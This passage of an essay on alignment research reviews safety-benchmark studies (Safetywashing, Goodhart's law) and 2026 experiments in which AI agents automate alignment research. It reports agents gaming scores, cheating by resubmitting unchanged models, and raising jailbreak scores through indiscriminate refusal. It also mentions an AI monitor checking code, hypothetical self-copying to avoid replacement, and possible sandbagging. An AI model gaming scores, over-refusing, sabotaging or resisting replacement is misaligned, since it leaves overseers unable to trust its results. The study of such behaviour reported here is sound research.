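The comparison partly supports both of them, since work that critics dismiss as superficial can turn out to matter, but a field can also reward the wrong things for years. The people who were wrong about language models eventually found out because the larger models plainly worked. Alignment researchers may not get such a clear correction in time to use it. The two did agree about interpretability. Wentworth thought it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long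 as it seemed to have.

Another reader thought Wentworth was far too confident in dismissing debate. The known objections to both debate and ELK concerned the worst case, and a method that fails in the worst case may still work well enough in practice. The reader also suspected that trial and error often looks hopeless because people give up at the first obstacle. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues has since ruled out some, but not all, approaches to ELK.

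Other replies defended research that produces measurable results because theorists get too little feedback. People are bad at following long chains of abstract reasoning without outside correction. One reader guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by persisting with unpromising ideas as by streetlighting, and pointed to the many research agendas of 2018 that had made little progress since. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, and if their lists conflict, most of them must be working on the wrong problems.

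This seems to be the most serious difficulty for Wentworth's remedy. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. In his experience, such people quickly see ways to approach the hard problems. But they would still need to know whether those approaches were working. One reader asked whether physicists who had tried this really made progress or just spent longer looking at the problems. The essay offers only Wentworth's own impressions, including his impressions of people he met at a theory conference.

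### When the score becomes the aim

Researchers who stick with an important problem can still go wrong by pursuing the score too hard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces this idea to economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

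Suppose a model's score on a fixed list of questions is a fairly good guide to its honesty. Once developers try to raise the score, they can train the model on those questions, report only the tests on which it did well, or tune its answers to please its raters. The score then increasingly measures how much effort went into raising it.

Goodhart's law doesn't mean that pursuing a measure always fails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes mathematical results on when it helps and when it does harm. One can think of a score as having two parts:

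score = true quality + error

If you try many methods and keep the one with the highest score, that method may be good, lucky, or a bit of both. If very good methods are more common than very large errors in the score, choosing by score keeps helping. If very large errors are more common, the top methods score well mainly because of error, and selecting for even higher scores no longer helps. In the worst cases, the quality of the chosen methods falls as their scores rise.

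For example, suppose there are a hundred methods for making a model honest, and their true quality ranges from 40 to 60 points. The scoring program measures 99 of them quite accurately, but the other triggers a bug and gets 95. Choosing the highest scorer then selects the method that triggered the bug. If nobody had tried that method, the same rule would have selected one of the better ones.

Besides making a measure less reliable, as Goodhart's law describes, pursuing a score can change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to state enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and gradually adopts that version instead. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps. Similarly, a researcher who wanted to make advanced AI safe might end up wanting to be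 first on a leaderboard. This could happen even with an excellent benchmark, since she can focus on a good measure of one part of safety and forget about the rest.

Value capture is a particular risk of gamification, or organising an activity around points, rankings or prizes. *Gamification in Science* (2019) reports how scientific analysts responded to game elements in a service for preserving their research. One proposed reward was a ribbon for contributing on a fifth day, which an analyst thought made little sense because people tend to do all their preserving in about three days. Another worry was that rewarding unbroken streaks would encourage people to work outside working hours, and the analysts expected that publicly displayed numbers could create social pressure. These scientists evidently saw the danger, but their comments don't show that anyone's values had changed. Direct evidence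 of value capture among alignment researchers is hard to find.

Nguyen admires how game players can care intensely about an arbitrary goal for an evening and then put it aside. A researcher could treat a benchmark the same way for the length of a project, but she would find it harder to put aside if her next grant depended on it.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measured capability

The evidence about the benchmarks themselves is better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score higher on safety benchmarks are safer or merely more capable. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, who had earlier offered academics a list of unsolved safety problems, contributed the idea for the study.

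The team compared 26 chat models in three steps:

1. They collected each model's results on 12 general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the results on the same scale.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model. They used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to give more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
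3. They ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

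| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
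| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

A higher score means greater safety in every row of the table. Scores on around half of the study's benchmarks closely tracked model capability, so a company could train a larger model without extra safety work and accurately report a better result on TruthfulQA. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

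Calibration shows how much can depend on the exact scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if the answers it calls 70% likely are right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, the score separates into two parts:

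Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but always gives 99% confidence. It is overconfident, but it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.0016 + 0.0475, or about 0.05, because it is right more often. In the real data, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among language models, while a rule that used only the calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%.

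The Brier score works for comparing different training methods on a single model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of using it only that way would last, because such norms tend to erode once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, for example, tests a model for bias with ambiguous questions. It also contains unambiguous ones for comparison, and scores on these have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the unambiguous questions as a measure of safety. In research on corrupted images, early scores corrected for a model's general ability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

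Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons for safetywashing. Companies want to appear responsible, grant applicants want to please funders who care about safety, and people tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety. Any of these could contribute, but a correlation can't show that anyone was trying to mislead.

A reader raised a good objection to the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. More capable models usually came out later, when developers also knew more about safety, so the two scores might rise together even if the safety benchmark doesn't measure capability. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation between capability and the weapons-knowledge score could turn positive. Someone could also get the correlation they wanted by choosing which models to include. A member of the team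 agreed that the correlations depend on the models and might not last, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will remain as models grow.

The high correlation in the scalable oversight results isn't surprising. Researchers built QuALITY partly to supply questions for experiments on whether people can get correct answers from a model that knows more than they do, and a model's own accuracy on those questions doesn't measure this. *Safetywashing* makes the more damaging claim that many oversight methods tested on such questions mainly make models better at answering questions.

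Ren and Wentworth partly agree about what has gone wrong, but propose almost opposite remedies. Wentworth wants more people who can do difficult theory. Ren and colleagues consider long verbal arguments a poor guide to how neural networks will behave, and want researchers to measure more. For example, people had made plausible arguments both that more capable models would automatically resist adversaries and that they wouldn't. The answer turned out to depend on the attack. Scores on ANLI, an older test made of deliberately confusing text, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability at all.

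### What newer studies have found

Designers can build a safety test that doesn't simply track capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures what models tend to do, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general language ability. But a test that is independent of capability can still be a poor guide to safety.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 143 (68%) used single-turn tests, in which a model gets one prompt and gives one reply, and 79% relied on pass or fail rates as their main measure. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and describes the exact counts as indicative.

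Single-turn tests are easy to run and repeat, but they provide little evidence about a system that works on a task for hours. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then have to say whether it would. An agent in the real situation would see a mass of office messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, an email mentioning an update, and a folder of deployment instructions. No one would tell it that there was a decision to make. To copy itself, it would also have to carry out a series of actions, whereas the model answering the questionnaire only has to choose an answer.

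They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that nobody knows yet how well a model's answers predict an agent's behaviour. Their criticism applies to MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark based on text adventure games. MACHIAVELLI passed the check in *Safetywashing*, as one of the tests whose scores did not rise with capability, but it could still fail to predict what an agent would do with real tools.

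Pass rates can mislead even when the individual judgements are right. In one example, Yu and colleagues combine a model's refusal rate with an estimate of how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of requests related to self-harm (97.8%) and requests for hateful content (95.1%). But requests for hateful content were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, so out of every 100,000 requests of all kinds, the model would give an estimated 7 harmful replies involving hateful content and 1 involving self-harm. These estimates don't account for how serious each kind of harm is, and only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of severity.

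Some scoring rules reward a model for exercising no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

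F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which distinguished between the records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. Yet it came first for safety on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. The AgentHarm score depends on how much of a task the agent completes, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can reasonably disagree, but a developer choosing a model by a single "safety" number would choose differently depending on the benchmark. The study is exploratory, and the independent researchers who conducted it ran each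 model once on each benchmark.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of disagreement on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several separate things, in which case the tests could all be sound but the shared label would be misleading.

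This study also covers BBQ. Models' rankings by accuracy on it matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. BBQ is also often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. *Safetywashing* had warned about BBQ scores two years earlier, so publishing a benchmark's flaw doesn't necessarily stop people from using its scores.

### Questions that don't fit the puzzle form

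Thomas Kuhn warned that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that cannot be reduced to puzzles, because they cannot be stated with the paradigm's tools. He argued that pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution.

This loss differs from streetlighting. The drunk knows his keys are in the park, and Alice knows ELK is important when she leaves it. In the case Kuhn describes, researchers may never recognise the missing question as part of their subject, so it can go unstudied without anyone avoiding it.

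Benchmarks give some idea of what a field leaves out. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues examined, 170 tested for risks that their designers had already identified and understood. Another 33 tested for new forms of anticipated risks, such as new ways of getting round a known safeguard. Five dealt with problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests had mostly ignored. Only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen. These proportions are fairly unsurprising, because designers must already have some idea of what could go wrong to write a test with an answer key.

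Ren and colleagues' study of safetywashing has a similar limit. It left out transparency, the detection of unusual inputs, and hidden backdoors in models because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks. That was sensible in a study of benchmarks, but a funder using the results to decide what to support would need to remember that these areas exist.

Research organised around scores and prizes leaves out some questions because they are about people and institutions more than models. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned is incomplete unless one says for whom, how closely, and at what cost. LaCroix considers how people settle such questions "comparatively under-theorised". One of LaCroix's examples is software that predicts crime from biased arrest records, where the people most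 affected have the least access to any means of correcting it. A researcher could measure how accurately the software predicts arrests, but a city would still have to decide who should be able to challenge the predictions.

One possible reply is that machine-learning researchers don't have to ask every question. LaCroix's paper appeared at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where such questions are normal. Funders can also write new questions for other disciplines, as the UK's Alignment Project did for economists.

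This answers part of the worry, but AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite work from their own field, so a question familiar to one group may not influence what the other builds. The loss is also hard to measure, because nobody can count questions that no one has thought of.

### The case for keeping score

The first argument for scores is that they give quick feedback. A researcher with a benchmark can learn in an afternoon that her idea doesn't work, while one without it may wait months for the opinion of a busy expert, who may be wrong. Wentworth's critics made a similar point about theorists. Frequent feedback matters most to newcomers, who don't yet have the judgement to manage without it.

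Scores can also reveal failures that a researcher would rather not find. Wang and colleagues initially thought that models better at recognising harmless records were worse at avoiding harmful tasks, because the two abilities seemed to have a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. When they extended the comparison to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from the larger set, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative. A researcher with only a general impression of the original seven models would have had no comparable way to discover the mistake.

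Measurement can settle some disputes that argument can't. For example, both sides had convincing arguments about whether capable models automatically resist adversaries, until researchers answered the question, at least for the models of the time, by measuring jailbreaks and older text attacks. Much of the best evidence against safety benchmarks also comes from running them on many models and comparing the results.

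A defender of scores can accept that researchers will game some of them and still prefer this to a field that can't measure its progress. Other people can examine the record a bad benchmark leaves and replace the benchmark with a better one. Without scores, funders would still have to choose whom to support. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warns that priorities would then depend on social accidents, such as what a popular person supports or what excites a particular grantmaker. Alice and Bob would still face selection, but by reputation, and it isn't obvious that this would be better for people working on hard problems.

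Many of the faults also have practical fixes that don't require researchers to give up scores. Ren and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report how closely it tracks capability. Yu and colleagues ask designers to state which risks a benchmark leaves out; only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed did this. Developers can report how often a model recognises harmless records as well as how often it catches unsafe ones, so that a program that labels every record unsafe no longer looks good.

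The defence works best when someone can occasionally check the score against the real aim. Developers of a chatbot, for example, can compare its test results with user complaints to find out whether they are selecting for quality or for errors in the score. Developers of a system that could do serious damage can't wait for complaints. The risk of selecting for error also grows with the number of methods tried, and AI agents can try far more in a year than human researchers can.

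## What happens when AI systems do the scored research?

When a program can score solutions to a concrete problem, an AI agent can work on the problem by itself, proposing a method, getting a score within hours and trying again. In the ELK contest, ARC's researchers had to read 197 proposals and make many judgement calls. In a study Anthropic released in August 2026, agents proposed 1,601 methods, and nobody had to read them to find out which scored best. So making a problem concrete now affects whether people can delegate it to AI agents, as well as who joins the field.

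Carlsmith gives two reasons why automation depends so much on evaluation. Developers can train an AI directly on evaluation results. Even if they don't, they can keep adjusting the system until it does the task well, provided they can tell when it does.

Researchers were looking for suitable tasks some years before the agents were good enough to do them. In 2022 Ought, which was developing an AI research assistant called Elicit, offered $200 to $2,000 for each alignment research task it accepted into a collection. Each task had to describe the intended user, specify a type of input and output, and include 2 to 20 worked examples. One of Ought's own tasks was to suggest a new approach to ELK and explain how that approach could fail.

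Ought hoped the collection would help settle a dispute about automating alignment research. Jan Leike wanted to use sufficiently aligned AI systems to do it, and Paul Christiano thought that getting good research out of early systems mattered about as much as doing the research directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that a system able to do such powerful work would already be dangerous. Ought added that if 70% of alignment were easy to automate and 30% impossible, the 30% would remain a bottleneck. If the whole job took people ten years, perfectly automating the easy part would still leave three years of work.

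These tasks had good answers but no scoring rule, so a person still had to judge whether a new ELK idea was as good as the example. One reader suggested having an AI search old writing on alignment for hidden mistakes, and thought a single real discovery would justify having someone sort through thousands of false alarms.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes how, by late 2025, AI companies were using language models to monitor other models' reasoning and spot attempted misuse. A model could write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description of the experiment and some supervision. The two 2026 studies also let agents choose the experiments.

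### One problem with one score

The first study used the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model has only a weaker model to learn from. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. They scored the results by performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weaker teacher and 1 is the ceiling.

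The teacher was a very small model, and the student was about eight times its size. In the main task, a model read two chatbot replies and had to pick the one that people preferred. Each agent had an isolated workspace but could post findings in a shared forum and use other agents' code. The correct answers were not in the workspaces, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. Anthropic also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the models or weighting some training examples more than others.

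Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents, which could invent new methods while the researchers were tuning known ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test data to choose between methods, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. This probably makes the 0.97 score too high. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the team had predicted. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

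One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, works by letting the student disagree with its teacher. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question and combines the teacher's answer with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model gives reply A a 30% chance of being the better one, but the teacher picks A. On questions like this, the teacher picks A 60% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

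(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39

The student therefore trains on a label that leans towards B, contrary to the teacher's answer. Once trained, the student predicts better than the original model, so the method uses its predictions to correct the labels again.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding. The second method the team tested got a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

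In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only half a point, within the range of chance. According to the technical report, the trial tested the 0.78 method I have just described, so it is not direct evidence about the one that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reports that the winning method failed this trial, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

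Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's own preferences on the real data were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the strong model gave A a 50% chance, the answer would be 0.6 and the label would follow the teacher. The team had asked the model only for a one-letter choice, and suspects that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

### Ten problems with several scores each

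The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten familiar faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user rather than telling the truth), giving in to jailbreaks, and reward hacking. Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research written by other agents. They trained small open models, and each method got about half an hour on a single processor.

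For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

This works like PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score, so nobody has to train a second model on correct answers to find it.

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third. The ordinary average is about 62%, but the geometric mean is about 34%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent couldn't do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring the rest.

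The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions. A separate AI monitor read the code for each method before it ran, to check that the agent wasn't using benchmark data or copying a more capable model's behaviour. For each fault, the researchers also kept back a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The last test used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model over several turns, and a judge rates the model's worst behaviour.

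According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no training in nearly all the Petri audits. A second monitor later checked the records and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, although the team notes that its agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

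The headline results don't show that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Every method still passed the capability check. The check could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss, because it rejected a method only when a drop was statistically clear, which at these sample sizes meant roughly 11 to 13 points.

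The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

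However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Using the geometric mean also put people at a disadvantage because they had only one try, and an otherwise good method scored zero if any one benchmark didn't improve. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison of ability.

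The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether average or best results are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while human researchers closed an average of 20% over six proposals. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Those two methods were also similar. Both used the model's own honest answers as examples to train it to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The researcher focused on the prompts where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

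### Why the second set of methods transferred better

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong training | Ten known faults |
| Score the agents tried to raise | PGR on one chat task | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
| What the agents submitted | Predictions on test questions | A trained model |
| Tests outside the agents' own tasks | Mathematics and coding | A hidden benchmark for each fault, and Petri audits |
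| Trial on larger models | No significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Gains on open models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger |

The best evidence for what made the difference comes from runs in which Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimising. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams tried to improve resistance to jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark. All three succeeded on their own benchmark, but on average their best methods made almost no difference on the others.

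Some methods raised their scores on the jailbreak benchmarks by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, a small-scale example of Goodhart's law. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Indiscriminate refusal is less likely to earn a high score when several benchmarks measure the same fault in different ways and a separate check tests how the model handles harmless requests.

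The geometric mean probably helped too, as did using the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further. Chen and colleagues didn't test the effect of either one separately.

The problems in the second study were also easier in one respect, because published research already contained promising remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a known technique. The tests of transfer also differed in difficulty, since moving a method to an open model less than five times the size is a smaller step than moving one from a tiny research model to a commercial system.

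Chen and colleagues worked with a production model but didn't repeat the April test. They had Claude Sonnet 5 search for fixes directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, roughly 2,400 training examples had closed 65% of the gap across ten faults taken together, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had spent those hours trying to improve its result on the same kind of Petri audit, so the 65% doesn't come from a hidden test. The study therefore doesn't settle whether a method that agents find on small models will improve a production one.

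Even with several benchmarks, higher scores may not keep improving safety. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, where a lower rating is safer, the untrained model got 7.5, a mid-ranked method got 5.4, and the top-ranked method got 5.7. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. They audited only four methods for each fault, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

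Neither study measured how a model behaves after release. The first used a student model far less capable than the superhuman system it represented. The second didn't test whether its gains would last through further training on other tasks, and it could only cover faults that already had benchmarks.

### Who should build the measures

The optimistic view is that people and agents can divide the work. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods on a scale people can't match, and people then refine the results. Wen and colleagues hope this will free researchers to work on vaguer and riskier problems. They expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good measures.

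Some evidence supports having people work on measurement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. Different starting points had helped a lot in the April study, but those were only vague suggestions. When the second team gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, the agents soon converged on the same family of methods. People still contributed a great deal to all of these runs, since the agents had read the published research and were working towards human-made benchmarks.

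The checks that people design can also change which submission wins. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, twelve agents worked on ten faults at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but a check rejected it because the resulting model refused harmless requests more often than the untrained one. The researchers had added this check in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6.

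Agents might be able to build the measures as well. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with benchmarks for AI research in general. An agent wrote ten tasks, tested other models on them, and revised them over ten rounds. Low scores alone couldn't show that the benchmark was good, because broken or impossible tasks also produce low scores. The team therefore used AI judges to check each version for faults such as leaked answers.

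Working alone, the agent produced tasks that were too easy. Claude Opus 5, which was not involved in the process, scored 98.0 out of 100 on them. On a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person gave the agent a one-sentence goal, and 65.9 when the person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed instructions lowered the score less, from 90.7 to 84.4.

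This supports having people build measures for now, but not very strongly. The unaided result comes from a single run, in which the agent also chose its own subject. The same model wrote the benchmarks and judged their quality. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

### Research without a score

Both studies dealt with the kind of research that is easiest to automate, where the aim is to make a number go up. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith had already listed weak-to-strong generalisation and reducing sycophancy as examples. He counts the ELK report as conceptual research, the kind he thinks people judge least reliably. Inventing problems for the agents may therefore be harder to automate than solving them.

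Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He thinks the first goal should be an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. That should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and it could do much of the remaining work. He expects reaching that goal to mostly require more experiments of the kind researchers already do, which AI systems could help with. Many of those experiments could then test ways of evaluating conceptual research.

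Researchers could test whether people can use an AI to get reliable answers in a subject they can't judge themselves. For example, they could keep some recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce them with the model's help. If the physicists succeeded, this would be some evidence that people can use an AI this way. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps readers find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, check whether what it learned carries over to somewhat harder ones, and use the result as a guide to how it might do on problems too hard for anyone to mark.

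Anthropic similarly hopes that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects. Developers could then use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. The April methods aren't yet general enough for this.

The main doubt is whether AI systems that succeed on problems whose answers people know will also succeed on problems whose answers they don't. Bowkis and colleagues think much of the remaining work consists of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement may be systematically wrong. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to such tasks, and they chose faults that already had benchmarks partly because it is safer to automate work that doesn't depend on open-ended human judgement. Carlsmith points out that experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standards an AI should meet. If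 the AI were secretly pursuing its own aims, it might withhold its best work or sabotage the research, and the tests would have to be much stricter.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that capabilities researchers can always recover from a failure and try again, while alignment researchers may not be able to. The reader concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort on automating alignment research would remove the disadvantage.

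Even with a good score, agents may not keep up the pace of these two studies. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious faults may appear only after a model has been working for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. An agent can test hundreds of methods when each takes half an hour to train, but if each test took three days, an agent running them one after another could complete only about 120 in a year.

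## Can the problem be divided before it is understood?

Assigning parts of the alignment problem to academics or AI agents requires first deciding how to divide it. Three people who replied to PabloAMC's 2022 post doubted that anyone knew enough to do that.

Steven Byrnes agreed that it would be great to have well-defined, widely accepted problems whose solutions reduced the danger, but wrote that "you can't just wish that into existence". The field was pre-paradigmatic because researchers were still looking for the right paradigms, not because anyone had chosen to keep it that way. Simon Skade thought that finding easy subproblems whose solutions would let us make AI safe was very likely much harder than solving them. Lukas Gloor suspected that anyone who could simplify the problem usefully might already have done the hardest part.

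Mathematicians face a similar difficulty. Once a mathematician has sketched a proof, she can split it into steps and give each one to a different student. Before that, she can only guess which steps would help, and her students may prove several results that are of no use in proving the theorem.

PabloAMC replied to Gloor that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, because the problems are terribly hard otherwise, and that even MIRI had done this with its imagined Jupiter-sized computer that makes diamond. PabloAMC admitted that people might oversimplify and called avoiding this the real challenge, but thought that researchers often know where to stop. The original post had also argued that the field could begin with several paradigms instead of one, as long as they let people solve something definite.

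In an established field, researchers often know where to stop because others have already tested the simplifications. Physics students learn to ignore air resistance for a falling cannonball but not for a feather, and they can check this by dropping both. Alignment researchers can't yet run a similar test on systems more capable than their overseers. PabloAMC's trust in the researchers' judgement therefore assumes some of the experience that the critics say is missing.

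Skade's standard is stricter than it needs to be, though. A subproblem can be worth solving for what people learn from it, even if its solution wouldn't be enough to make AI safe. In the same discussion, Skade cited Einstein, who derived relativity mostly from thought experiments, as an example of the reasoning that alignment needs. But those thought experiments, about moving trains and falling lifts, were drastically simplified problems. They support Skade's view in another way, since Einstein chose the simplifications himself rather than taking them from a list.

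### A division proposed in 2023

A 2023 forum post proposed dividing the problem in two. The aim was to let most alignment researchers work as mathematicians and ordinary scientists do, even if the separate pieces turned out to be harder. One part would be to build a program that can optimise any mathematically defined function. The other would be to state human values, and the things in the world they refer to, in purely mathematical language. People could then give that statement to the optimiser and ask for a plan.

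The first half has a fairly exact statement. Let f be a function, defined by a formula of arithmetic, that gives every string of text a score between 0 and 1. The task is to find an efficient program A that takes f and produces a string A(f) such that

expected f(A(f)) ≥ expected f(h)

where h is the string that any person or organisation would produce if they tried to maximise f. "Expected" refers to our own best estimate, since we may be unable to calculate f. The comparison excludes people who hold cryptographic secrets, because nobody can be expected to beat the owner of a password at guessing it.

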